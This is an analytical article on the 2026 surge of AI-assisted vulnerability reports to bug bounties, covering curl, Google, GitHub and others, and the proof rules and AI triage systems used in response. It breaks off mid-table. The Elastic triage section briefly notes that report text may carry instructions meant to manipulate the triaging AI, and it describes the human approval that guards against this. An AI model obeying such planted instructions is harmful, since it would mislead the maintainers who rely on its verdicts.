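If the estimates are about right, curl received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024 but found fewer real flaws in them. By April 2026 the share of valid reports had recovered, but reports that were not vulnerabilities were arriving at four times the 2024 rate. Maintainers can therefore have far more reports to reject even when the valid share is healthy.

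Many of the rejected reports were still useful. Until November, about 43% of the year's reports described what Stenberg calls "just a bug". If another 15% were vulnerabilities throughout, 58 of every 100 reports gave curl something to fix. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that reports of invented flaws had been "practically gone" since spring, and that he no longer called AI-assisted reports "slop" because they were typically accurate. Many also came with good reproducers, which used to be a difficult part of the reporter's job. Duplicates, however, now arrived regularly. In his April post, Stenberg took them as a sign of AI use, because two people working by hand would not have written such detailed reports of the same flaw.

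The reports had improved, but the workload was still unmanageable. By late May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them and worried about his teammates. The maintainers closed the inbox for all of July, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. They expected a great many reports when it reopened but got seven in the first week, one of them valid, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. At the April rate, about 36 people would have had something to report in July, so most of them either had not saved their findings or were in no hurry to send them.

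The relief ended in October, when curl received about ten reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. From 26 October, the project asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, did not expect this to reduce the work per report, but hoped that more people would share it. The drawback was that attackers would learn of minor flaws a little sooner.

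The number of confirmed flaws also exceeded the project's forecasts. In May, curl's developers thought they might publish 55 CVEs by the end of the year. They had published 45 by mid-September, with at least 20 more on the way, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, reported that another 24 came out with the October release. On 5 December, a further 19 were waiting for the next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. If all 19 are published, the year's total will be 88.

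Some signs suggest that the valid share has fallen since. In early November, Anthropic's scanning service for open source projects, which curl had asked to join, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five of them, or 11%, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. But curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have counted some of those 36 as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Later that month, the project received eight reports in a week and confirmed none, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. That could easily be chance, since with a valid share of 15%, about a quarter of batches of eight would contain no vulnerability. The trend will be harder to follow from now on because most reports arrive on GitHub, which Stenberg says makes them harder to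 count.

### Did ending the payments solve curl's problem?

Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January, and by spring it was getting hardly any invented reports. The money may have attracted them. In mid-March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* noted that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward, as one would expect if the people who wanted money had gone elsewhere.

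But AI models improved over the same months. Stenberg had never seen a valid AI-assisted report before, but now he found AI in almost every report, and about 15% of them were valid. Asked what curl had done to bring this about, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better tooling can't be the only cause, since curl had dropped its bounty, but the question was about the jump in quality in March, a month after the payments ended.

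Other projects' experience supports him. In April, Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether others saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and people receiving many reports were probably more likely to answer. Still, these projects are unlikely to have all recently stopped paying for reports. Most reports to the Linux kernel's security list had also become correct by April, according to a comment by list member Willy Tarreau quoted in Willison (2026).

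There is also some evidence that payment affects the quality of reports. Nextcloud, which makes open source file-sharing software, was paying for reports when it complained of poor ones in April. Google still paid for product vulnerabilities in its upper two tiers when it made a similar complaint in October. People reporting flaws to either could use the same improved tools as those reporting to curl, so if better tools were enough to get rid of bad reports, both programmes should have benefited too.

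However, the reports Google and curl received may have been more alike than their descriptions suggest. If 15% of reports to curl are valid, the other 85% are not vulnerabilities, and Google could fairly call that a "vast majority". Stenberg considers the slop problem over because about half of that 85% describe real bugs and very few are made up. Google might reject the same reports as invalid and see no improvement.

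Curl's figures can't separate the effect of money from the effect of better tools, because both changed within a few weeks. Comparing Node.js with a similar project that kept paying might separate them. Node.js lost its rewards in spring but kept taking reports through HackerOne, so a change of platform doesn't complicate its figures as it does curl's. Better tools should reduce the share of invented reports at both projects, so a larger drop at Node.js after its rewards ended would suggest that money had played a part.

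Whatever the effect on quality, ending the payments did not keep the number of reports to curl down for long. Some of the biggest senders didn't need a bounty. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, mentioned that most of the reports in curl's queue in early September came from Aisle, a company that uses AI to search code for flaws. The batch of 45 in November came from Anthropic. Such companies can gain more from being credited with finding a flaw in famous software than from a few hundred dollars. This probably helps explain why curl still gets good reports for free, and a less famous project can't count on the same.

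### Other programmes that stopped paying

Several other programmes cut back in 2026, for different reasons. Slashdot covered the Internet Bug Bounty and Node.js, and Computing covered Nextcloud.

| Programme | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Bug Bounty | Paused new submissions in spring | Findings had outgrown the capacity to fix them |
| Node.js | Stopped paying, still accepts reports | Lost its funding from the Internet Bug Bounty |
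| Nextcloud | Paused its bounty in April | A "massive increase of low-quality reports" |

The Internet Bug Bounty, funded by large software companies, had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to discoveries and 20% to repairs. That split made sense when finding flaws was the hard part, but HackerOne said it was now looking for incentives that would lead to lasting repairs.

Giving repairs a larger share of the money would not fund much work by itself. Over 14 years, the $1.5 million averaged about $107,000 a year, of which around $21,000 went to repairs. At the $72 an hour implied by Contrast Security's estimate, $21,000 pays for about 300 hours, or less than two months of one engineer's time, for all the projects the programme covered. Even the full $107,000 would pay for less than one full-time engineer.

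The maintainers of Node.js still have to triage every report, so losing the rewards saves them work only if it discourages people from sending bad ones. It may also discourage some careful researchers, who now have to spend days on a flaw without pay.

Nextcloud's complaint was closer to Google's. Nextcloud said it hoped to restore its bounty once better filtering was available, which implies that it still considered good reports worth paying for.

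The evidence on Intel is weaker because it comes from Garland's list of suspended bounties. That list was wrong about HackerOne, so it is an unreliable source for why Intel stopped paying.

### What the bounty platforms counted

Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for companies including OpenAI, Motorola and T-Mobile, rose fourfold over three weeks in March, the sharpest increase that any of the platforms reported. Most of those submissions were poor, but the number of real flaws reported may still have gone up. If a quarter of reports were valid before the surge and a tenth during it, 100 reports with 25 real flaws would have become 400 reports with 40. Bugcrowd's clients would have learned of more flaws, but they would have had to reject 360 reports instead of 75.

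A three-week surge can also have a narrower cause than a year-long one, such as a newly released tool or a handful of people running automated systems. Ross McKerchar, head of information security at the security company Sophos, described several kinds of sender to the Financial Times, according to Computing. Some were amateurs trying AI for the first time, and others were seasoned researchers misled by their AI agents. He was most critical of experienced AI developers who had built fully automated scanning and submission systems, which he said were "creating absolute carnage". Limiting the number of reports per account could help a lot if a few such developers account for much of the volume, but it would do little against thousands of amateurs who send one bad report each.

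HackerOne's figures cover a longer period. It reported that submissions rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share that identified real vulnerabilities held steady at 25%. One might take this to mean that the increase was almost entirely noise, but the arithmetic says otherwise:

| | A year earlier | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 176 |
| Valid | 25 | 44 |
| Invalid | 75 | 132 |

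Of the 76 additional reports, 19 were valid, the same share as before, so both valid and invalid reports to companies on the platform rose by 76%. At four hours per report, review time per real flaw would have stayed at 16 hours, but total review time would have grown from 400 hours to 704. A company with enough reviewers might welcome the extra findings despite the added work, but a volunteer project whose reviewers were already busy would fall behind.

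The steady 25% is an average that could hide large differences between programmes. If half of all reports went to programmes where the valid share had risen to 40%, and half to programmes where it had dropped to 10%, the platform's average would still be 25%. Companies in the first group would be pleased with AI-assisted research, while those in the second might be closing their bounties. And if HackerOne counts correct duplicates as valid, the 44 valid reports could describe fewer than 44 separate flaws.

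HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, was more positive than Bugcrowd. She said the company had recently seen more "higher quality" AI-assisted submissions and warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright. HackerOne earns its money from bounty programmes and has an interest in keeping customers from closing them, but curl's experience on the same platform is consistent with her account.

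### A survey of open source contributors

The Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and many other open source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers about AI. Zorz (2026) reported the results on 26 October in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. They concern proposed code changes, not vulnerability reports, but are relevant because the same maintainers often handle both.

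Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the changes submitted to their projects were low quality or AI-generated, rising to close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work, while maintainers of smaller projects named code quality.

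These percentages are respondents' impressions. The question also grouped "low quality or AI-generated" changes together, so good changes written with AI count too, and the figure could rise just because competent programmers use AI more. The estimate for large projects comes from only some of the 234 respondents, so the gap between a quarter and a third may not mean much.

Contributors gave a more favourable account of their own work. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. They may have overstated their care, or careless contributors may have been less likely to answer the survey. But both accounts could be true. If nine careful people submit one good change each and one careless person submits three bad ones, a quarter of the changes are bad even though 90% of the contributors are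 careful.

About a third of projects had a formal policy that allowed AI-assisted contributions, a tenth banned them, and the rest had nothing in writing or were still working on it. Under most existing policies, contributors were expected to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for checking the result, but about one contributor in five said they never disclosed it. Three in four maintainers used AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Respondents who used AI said it cut their code review time by more than 40%, but it saved less time on harder tasks, and about one developer in five said it slowed them down on the most complex ones. If the same is true of vulnerability reports, AI will save maintainers the least time on the hardest ones.

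In his slides of 6 October, Stenberg described the flood at curl as limited to vulnerability reports. On 24 October he wrote that code changes made with AI had risen steeply over the past month, and that some came from people who did not seem to understand what they were submitting. Curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they used AI. But by late November it had also merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Many of the newcomers were getting help from AI, and some were sending in fixes for bugs they found in the public reports.

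## Rules that demand proof or remove the reward

Curl's maintainers can enforce their limit of two open proposals without judging a proposal's quality or whether AI wrote it. Bug bounties can apply similarly mechanical rules to vulnerability reports. Some rules make reports harder to submit, by demanding evidence or limiting submissions, and others lower the reward. Google tried both kinds on the OSS VRP in the spring of 2026, about six months before it closed the product vulnerability category.

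### Requiring a reproducer

A reproducer exposes many invented flaws quickly, because the recipient can run it and see that nothing happens. In May 2026 GitHub began requiring reports to the bounty program for its own platform to include a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve. It now treats a report as incomplete if the researcher only argues that a flaw could lead to harm. GitHub said it had "no problem with researchers using AI tools", provided they check the output before sending it.

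This can save reviewers a lot of time. If a reproducer takes ten minutes to run, a reviewer can test 100 of them in about 17 hours, whereas 100 full reviews at four hours each take 400 hours. Only the reports that pass need a full review. But the recipient has to be able to run the evidence. The HTTP/3 report to curl included fabricated debugger output.

The rule also moves some of the checking to the sender, who has to run the code to know that the test works. One researcher, who used AI to search packages written in the programming language Rust and some larger projects, described the results on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). By early August the researcher had confirmed 63 findings with a running proof of concept, a step the researcher called "the main quality gate". The researcher had sent 71 reports by then, and maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 of them. The totals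 don't show how many of the other 38 the maintainers had rejected and how many were still pending.

Requiring a reproducer does much less to filter out reports of real coding mistakes that no attacker can reach. GitHub's requirement that researchers demonstrate impact addresses these reports, but it is harder for honest researchers to meet. Some real flaws appear only when two events happen within a fraction of a second of each other, and a researcher can be right about such a flaw without managing to trigger it. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, whose latest news item dates from December 2024, describes a compromise in which researchers can report a flaw with a test case first and submit a working exploit later, preferably within six weeks.

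Chrome's rules also weaken the incentive to report first and check later. Only the first "actionable" report of a flaw, meaning one with enough evidence to validate it, can earn a reward. Someone who rushes out an unchecked description can therefore lose the reward to someone who reports later but includes a test case.

Projects that pay nothing for reports can also demand proof. In April, Willy Tarreau proposed guidance for the Linux kernel that would let maintainers ignore AI-assisted reports nobody has verified by hand, according to the draft quoted by Greg KH (2026), another kernel developer. Maintainers would still have to read enough of each report to tell whether the sender had verified it.

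### What Google changed in March

Google's new proof requirement covered memory corruption in the two upper tiers of projects. According to Rudra, researchers could meet it by reproducing the fault in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open source, or by pointing to a patch that the project's maintainers had already merged.

OSS-Fuzz feeds programs huge numbers of unusual inputs through fuzz targets, small pieces of code that each pass the inputs to one part of a project, and records the crashes. Google required reports to use an existing fuzz target, so people could not write their own test that misused a function until it broke. The rule also excluded honest researchers' reports of flaws in code that no target covered. It favoured flaws that Google needed the least help finding, because OSS-Fuzz already runs those targets and might have found the same crashes eventually.

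A merged patch is stronger evidence in one respect, since a maintainer has decided that the code needed changing. Requiring one filters out invented flaws and most trivial ones. But the researcher has to write a fix and get it through review before earning anything, and the review takes maintainers' time instead of the bounty staff's. Merging a fix in public can also reveal the flaw before users have installed the new version. And a merged patch doesn't prove that the bug was a vulnerability, since maintainers also accept fixes for harmless bugs.

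Google went further in an April update to the same blog post. For OT2 and OT3 projects, it stopped offering rewards and public credit for product vulnerabilities and the catch-all category of other security issues. It also cut the top supply-chain reward in OT2 to $3,133.70, less than a quarter of the 2025 maximum for standard projects.

Google asked for stronger proof but did not ban AI-generated reports, although some outlets said it had. CSO Online opened its article of 20 March by stating that Google would no longer accept such submissions, but the passage it quoted from Google's post asks only for "higher-quality proof (like OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch) for certain tiers". A researcher could meet that condition by reproducing a flaw in OSS-Fuzz, whether they had found it with AI or by hand. The coverage might have led honest researchers to stop reporting sound AI-assisted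 findings, while people who send reports in bulk could have denied using AI.

### Limiting who can report, and what

In July, GitHub (2026) began requiring a minimum Signal score for its public programme. Signal is a HackerOne score that reflects how a researcher's earlier reports turned out. Researchers below the threshold can send only a limited number of reports while they build a record.

Such a limit can make checking profitable. Suppose someone has 250 AI-generated findings, of which five (2%) are real, and each real one would earn $2,000, GitHub's new reward for a flaw of medium severity. With no limit, sending all 250 unchecked costs about $125 and brings in $10,000. With a limit of five reports, sending five at random brings in $200 on average. Checking all 250 at $20 each costs $5,000, but lets the sender submit the five real ones and collect $10,000.

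A limit on reports per account works only if each sender has a single account. Someone with 50 accounts can still send all 250 reports. The limit also forces a careful newcomer who finds six flaws in a week to hold some back. A good record is imperfect evidence too, because a researcher can earn it through manual work and later trust an AI agent too much.

Programmes can also narrow what they cover. GitHub publishes a list of ineligible findings, such as missing security headers with no demonstrated attack, and closing a report on one of these can lower the sender's Signal. GitHub also says many reports describe harm to a user who downloads a malicious repository. Many of these reports are well written and technically accurate, but GitHub doesn't count the problem as a flaw in its platform because it regards trusting a repository as the user's decision. Publishing the threat model should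 help honest researchers, and even an AI tool can check a finding against it before anyone sends a report.

A narrower scope risks excluding flaws that attackers can use. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (Attack & Defense, 2026) describes a milder approach that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, took in March. Mozilla reserved its highest reward for attacks that escape the browser's sandbox and take control of a more privileged process. Attacks on other sandboxed processes still count as "High Impact" but no longer earn the top amount.

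### Paying less, or nothing

Lower rewards discourage careful researchers before they discourage people who send AI-generated reports in bulk. A generated report that costs $0.50 and has a 2% chance of success is profitable on average at any reward above $25. A researcher who spends $200 worth of time on a report with an 80% chance of success needs at least $250 to break even. Cutting a reward from $1,000 to $100 would therefore drive away the careful researcher and leave the bulk sender an average profit of $1.50 per report.

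GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every severity level from 27 July, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw now earns $10,000, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more, and a minor one earns $250. GitHub combined the cut with its Signal requirement and created an invitation-only tier that pays $30,000 or more for critical flaws. Established researchers can still earn what they used to, so newcomers bear most of the loss.

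Removing the reward deters people who want only money, though curl's experience shows that plenty of others will keep sending reports. Google also withdrew credit in its lower tiers, which removed another motive. GitHub took a milder approach and now sends branded merchandise instead of cash for low-risk findings that lead it to improve its code or documentation. Both policies also deny payment to honest researchers.

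### Chrome and Android

Google revised its Chrome and Android bounties in the same spring, and it could be more selective there than in the OSS VRP. For Chrome, it now prefers a short report containing a reproducer and whatever else its staff need to validate the flaw and pass it to the right team. In the announcement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google explained that AI had made long write-ups effortless, while its own tools had become better at explaining bugs and suggesting fixes. These changes removed much of the value of a researcher's explanation, but a working test was still as useful as before.

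The base reward for a memory safety flaw in Chrome fell to $500, with multipliers if an attacker can reach the flaw and exploit it. Researchers pointed out that some rewards were now a tenth of what they had been. Google also phased out bonuses from 2025 for certain advanced exploits, citing a surge of AI-driven submissions, but promised special versions of Chrome that would make such attacks easier for researchers to demonstrate.

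The multipliers address the problem of unreachable code by paying little for reports of a real but unreachable overflow and more for reports that show a route to the overflow. However, a $500 base is still far above the $25 at which a bulk sender breaks even, so most of the filtering has to come from the reproducer.

For Android, Google raised the largest rewards and concentrated on flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. It stopped covering most flaws in the Linux kernel outside the parts it maintains, unless a researcher can prove that they are exploitable on Android or Google's own devices. It also offered strong incentives for reports that include a proposed patch. These are some of the maximum rewards:

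| What the researcher demonstrates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a Pixel phone's Titan M security chip that needs no action by the user and persists | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| The same takeover without persistence | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Theft of data from the phone's secure element | $250,000 | $375,000 |

A proposed patch is weaker evidence of a flaw than a merged patch, because AI can write a plausible fix for a flaw that doesn't exist. A proposed patch still helps when the flaw is real. Chrome's older rules paid a bonus of $500 to $2,000 only if Google used the patch, which gave researchers a reason to make sure it worked.

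*Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google acknowledged a single report might earn less but expected to pay out more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million of 2025. The total can rise even if the average reward halves, as long as Google pays for more than twice as many flaws. A single $1.5 million award would also add almost 9% to the 2025 total without helping anyone else. The forecast is therefore weak evidence of what a typical researcher will earn, and Google made it before it closed part of the OSS VRP.

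Google's partial reversal of the Chrome cuts in October may mean that the lower rates had put off people it wanted to hear from.

### What the pause shows about the March rules

The October pause shows that the spring rules did not reduce the OSS VRP's workload enough, but it does not show how many invalid reports they stopped. Suppose the programme had been getting 100 invalid reports a month, the rules deterred 70% of them, and the number of people trying then tripled. Google would still receive 90 a month, almost as many as before, although it would have received 300 without the rules. The rules might also have deterred nobody. Outsiders cannot tell unless Google publishes counts from before and after March, by type of flaw and tier of project.

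The proof requirement also covered only memory corruption, so a report that Angular ignored a sandbox setting, or that a function failed to remove dangerous content from a web page, needed no new evidence. Go and the languages used for Angular prevent most memory corruption, so the requirement would rarely have affected reports about either project. If the invalid reports in October mostly concerned other kinds of flaw, Google could have extended the requirement to them before closing the category. Unless the submission form automatically rejects reports without proof, someone still has to open each one to check.

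GitHub's experience suggests that a wider requirement might not have been enough either. Two months after it began requiring working proofs of concept, GitHub introduced the Signal threshold to reduce "low-effort and AI-generated reports". But two months is a short trial, and many senders may not have read the new rules.

Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, is more pessimistic and compares vulnerability reports to the rats' tails for which the colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty in 1902. People cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Martin argues that a report, like a tail, is a stand-in for what the recipient wants, and that demanding proof removes the fakes but doesn't help when real flaws are reported faster than people can fix them. Martin writes for Xint, a security company with products to sell, but the argument fits curl well. It fits Google's pause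 less well, because Google complained about invalid reports.

### Whether to pause

The argument for a pause is that it saves reviewers' time immediately, because nobody has to open a report to reject it. Markovic wrote that the flood of reports had overwhelmed open source maintainers as well as Google's engineers. If 5% of reports are valid and each report takes four hours to review at $72 an hour, Google would save $5,760 of labour for each report of a real flaw it gave up. If Google's staff and AI agents can find and fix comparable flaws for less, users may be safer with the category closed. Google hasn't published the figures needed to settle this, but it has more ways of finding flaws in its own code than a volunteer project does.

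A pause also gives Google time to redesign the programme without changing the rules for researchers every few months, as it did in March, April and October.

The argument against a pause is that it treats the most careful researcher the same as the worst bulk sender. Someone who has spent months learning how Go's libraries work can't easily apply that knowledge to Google Cloud, and may take it to another company's bounty instead. Attackers can keep looking for flaws with the same AI tools. According to Chromium's FAQ, exploit brokers may pay more than Google, but Google offers other benefits, including public acknowledgement, direct contact with its engineers and a quick fix. The FAQ concerns Chrome, but a researcher who finds a flaw in an affected open source project now loses those benefits as well as the money. If the project lists its own security contact, the researcher can report the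 flaw there without pay, but bulk senders can use that contact too, which would shift the load to the maintainers.

How long a pause lasts affects which argument is stronger. Curl announced in June that it would close its inbox for July, so researchers knew how long they would wait. Google's pause has no end date, and its promised update was three to six months away when the category closed. Few careful researchers will give up on a programme after a month, but many will have found other work after half a year.

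Google could have kept the category open to people with a record of valid reports. It paid more than 700 researchers across its programmes in 2025, so it already has a list to start from. This restriction would still have excluded newcomers, but it would have admitted many of the people most likely to submit useful reports.

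## Using AI to sort incoming reports

A programme that wants to keep accepting reports can have AI read them first. Elastic, which makes search and security software, built a system for this after its bug bounty received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer there spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, which costs $36 to $72 at $72 an hour. The AI costs about $2 a report, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*.

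Arntz proposes letting AI validate submissions. This involves several jobs, and AI does some much better than others. Mechanical checks are the easiest, and the hardest jobs depend on how people use the software.

### Checking the code and finding duplicates

The easiest check is whether the code cited in a report exists in the version the report names. This would have caught the invented function in the HTTP/3 report sent to curl. The *HackenProof Triage Skill*, a reusable tool for AI agents handling reports to the bounty platform HackenProof, checks the version and whether the submission is in scope. A mismatch isn't always a reason to close a report, because a maintainer may have renamed the function since the release the researcher tested.

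This check probably catches less than it used to. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reporting in open source projects, found that reports involving AI are becoming more complete and reliable, although a complete report can still be invalid. A report can also describe real code but a flaw that has already been fixed. Projects make many security fixes without announcing them, and according to the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), AI can repackage such a fix as a new discovery. Searching public records won't reveal that the flaw is gone, but running the reproducer on the current version will.

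Finding duplicates takes more judgement. Suppose one report blames the function that reads a length without checking it, and another blames the function that later uses the length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) would count these as duplicates in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, because one small fix repairs both. The AI reviewer in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) is instructed to also require the same location in the code, so it would probably treat the reports as separate.

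Kim and colleagues tested their AI judge, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on 48 reports of ten known Windows flaws. It recognised every duplicate in all three rounds, whereas comparing the functions active at each crash would have produced a count of 20 flaws. The test included no separate flaws with similar crashes, so it couldn't show how often the judge merges reports it should keep apart. The researchers' main experiments give some idea of this. Human reviewers reversed none of 27 merges in one experiment and seven of 70 in another. In a bounty, each of those seven merges would have denied a researcher the reward for a new flaw.

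*PROBE* (2026), a study of AI bug finding, tested whether AI could match findings to known bugs. It used 307 findings from three projects, 67 of which experts had already matched. The AI identified 65 or 66 of the 67 in each run and added at most one false match, at a cost of $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings. Duplicate matching therefore looks like a good use of AI, as long as a person can undo a merge.

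### Running the reproducer

Code that a stranger submits to reproduce a bug may be an attack on whoever runs it. To limit this risk, Elastic uses two temporary virtual machines. One reads the report without running any of its code, and the other tries the researcher's steps in a container without internet access. Both shut down after 30 minutes. The report's text may also contain instructions meant to manipulate the AI. Elastic's AI can't close a report or write to the researcher by itself, so a person would still have to approve a manipulated verdict.

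*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) distinguishes flaws that a machine can confirm from those that depend on context. Czarniak works for Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. If a report claims that a flaw crashes a program, a machine can check whether it does. But if a report claims that users can see records they shouldn't, someone has to know which records the company meant them to see. When a test of such a flaw fails, AI can't reliably tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the test was wrong. It may also crash an unrelated program and count that as a success.

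Even crashes can take more than one attempt to reproduce. Kim and colleagues ran each reproducer four times on fresh machines. Of the 248 flaws they confirmed, 62 had a reproducer that failed at least once, and a single attempt per report would have missed about 11% of the reports they accepted. Their system rejected 58 reports, ten of them because the reproducer exceeded the time limit for building, which doesn't show whether the flaw was real.

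If a report comes without a reproducer, AI can try to create one. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 known, critical flaws in web applications. Given the type and location of each flaw, its system confirmed 12 of them, or 30%. A simpler AI agent with the same information confirmed 17.5%, and existing tools without that information confirmed 10%. A programme that closed every report AXE's system couldn't confirm would have rejected 28 real flaws, so the paper says that unconfirmed reports should still go to a person.

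Czarniak recommends discarding a finding if its test fails. That advice is for companies whose AI agents search their own code, where nobody outside the company needs to know about a discarded finding. Following it is riskier in a bounty program, because the person who sent the report knows about the flaw.

### Judging the effect and ranking reports

A report can include a working reproducer for a bug that gives an attacker nothing. To catch such reports, Elastic's system assesses who the realistic attacker is, what access they already have, and whether the flaw gives them more.

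The answers often depend on facts about the product. Several of Elastic's features fetch data from user-supplied addresses. A general-purpose model may flag this as a vulnerability, but Elastic designed the features to work that way and counts it as a vulnerability only when someone bypasses a restriction. Elastic found such errors by comparing the AI's recommendations on a sample of 300 old reports with its engineers' decisions, and added rules to prevent them. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 75% to 84%, and the share of the AI's acceptances that were correct rose from 52% to 68%. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu reached a similar conclusion at the software company Splunk, finding that a better model still lacks information about a product's boundaries and recurring false alarms.

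Rating severity is harder still. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight models rate 240 reports from the bounty platform Huntr on the standard severity scale. The best prompted model chose the correct level for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 42.9% for a conventional text classifier and 39.2% for answering "medium" every time. When the models were wrong, they usually rated the flaw as too severe. With a worked example in the prompt, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

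Most of those models are old, including GPT-4o, but newer ones can make the same kind of mistake. Feng and colleagues also gave four reports to Claude Opus 5.5, which inferred from one of them that an attacker could take over an account, although the reporter had never claimed this. Some of the errors may be differences of judgment, since three of the four reports had two published ratings that differed.

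Kim and colleagues got better results with GPT-6 Sol, which matched the vendor's label in 95% of its answers about 30 public reports. The model had an easier task, choosing among four kinds of impact for flaws in one operating system.

Overrating severity is a particular problem in a queue, because urgent flaws are harder to pick out if AI rates most minor ones as medium or high. Senders who exaggerate can make this worse. Elastic found that in over 30% of analyses, early versions of its system had adopted the report's wording without checking it. The company now has a second AI assess the report before seeing the first one's analysis, and sends serious disagreements to an engineer.

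### Systems in use

HackerOne has built AI into its platform under the name Hai. In February 2026 it added an agent that checks whether a reported vulnerability exists, according to Security Boulevard's *HackerOne Adds AI Agent to Validate Vulnerabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* advertises the gain in speed, and Anthropic supplies the model. Bugcrowd also offers AI triage. These are the companies' own figures:

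| Operator | What AI does | What people do | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Picks out duplicates and out-of-scope reports | Review the remaining reports | Validation 75% faster |
| Bugcrowd | Flags likely duplicates and critical flaws | Check the likely duplicates | 98% for each task |
| Elastic | Analyses reports and runs some reproducers | Make the final decision on every report | 85% agreement with past human decisions |
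| Splunk | Gathers evidence and posts a verdict internally | Can change the verdict, decide on rewards | Up to 20 times faster |

None of these figures measures the share of real flaws that the AI would reject. Bugcrowd's AI could be 98% accurate at identifying critical flaws and still miss many of them if they are rare. Nitu's colleagues sometimes ask for a figure like "99% confidence", but Nitu calls such a number "decoration, not an accuracy metric" unless it comes from a test with known answers.

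Elastic's 85% does come from such a test, on 764 old reports. But engineers close most reports, so a system that rejected every report would also have agreed with them more than half the time. Elastic had also calibrated its rules on all of its roughly 3,300 past reports, probably including those 764. New reports may be harder, and Elastic says performance on those is what matters.

The order in which AI and people see a report also matters. HackerOne says its analysts review the reports that remain after AI has picked out duplicates and out-of-scope ones. Elastic's system analyses only reports that HackerOne's AI has marked for validation, so if that AI wrongly left a report unmarked, Elastic's own AI would never check it.

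Google uses automated triage for Chrome, which by March had received more outside reports than in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google says the system, which combines fixed rules with AI, first filters out spam, duplicates and reports that don't clearly describe a Chrome vulnerability, then tests the reproducers. Google was already triaging Chrome reports this way in July, well before it closed the OSS VRP category. However, Chrome is one product with a large security team, while the OSS VRP covers many unrelated projects, each with its own threat model.

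Volunteers have fewer people to do the same work. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer describes triaging 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI, and usually finding three to five duplicates. *Copilot or Culprit?* reports that maintainers increasingly use AI to investigate code and recommend fixes. But a system like Elastic's also needs someone to pay for it and keep its rules up to date.

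### What a 90% filter would do

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 50 describe real flaws. A filter that is right 90% of the time on both real and invalid reports passes 45 real ones and 95 invalid ones, and rejects five real flaws. At four hours per report, reviewing those that pass takes 560 hours instead of 4,000, or about 12 hours per real flaw instead of 80. But 68% of the reports that pass are invalid, because invalid reports outnumbered real ones by 19 to one before filtering.

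The filter saves 688 hours of work for every real flaw it loses, or 86 hours if a review takes half an hour. Before automation, Chrome's staff spent between five minutes and half an hour or more on each report, so a team like theirs saves much less time for each flaw lost.

*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models sort real bounty reports. The researchers collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne's users had made public, 86% of them valid. In their test, GPT-5 judged 82% of reports correctly, a lower score than accepting every report would have achieved. It identified only 27.5% of the invalid reports. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on past decisions, identified 42.5%.

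GPT-5 did much better when it could consult similar past reports along with the reasons for rejecting the invalid ones. Zheng and colleagues tried this on reports of leaked information, where the share of invalid reports it recognised rose from 29% to 86%. Adding the programme's written scope instead reduced overall accuracy from 78% to 70%. Applied to the same 1,000 reports, the measured rates give roughly these results:

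| Filter | Real flaws passed | Real flaws rejected | Invalid reports passed | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 950 | 4,000 |
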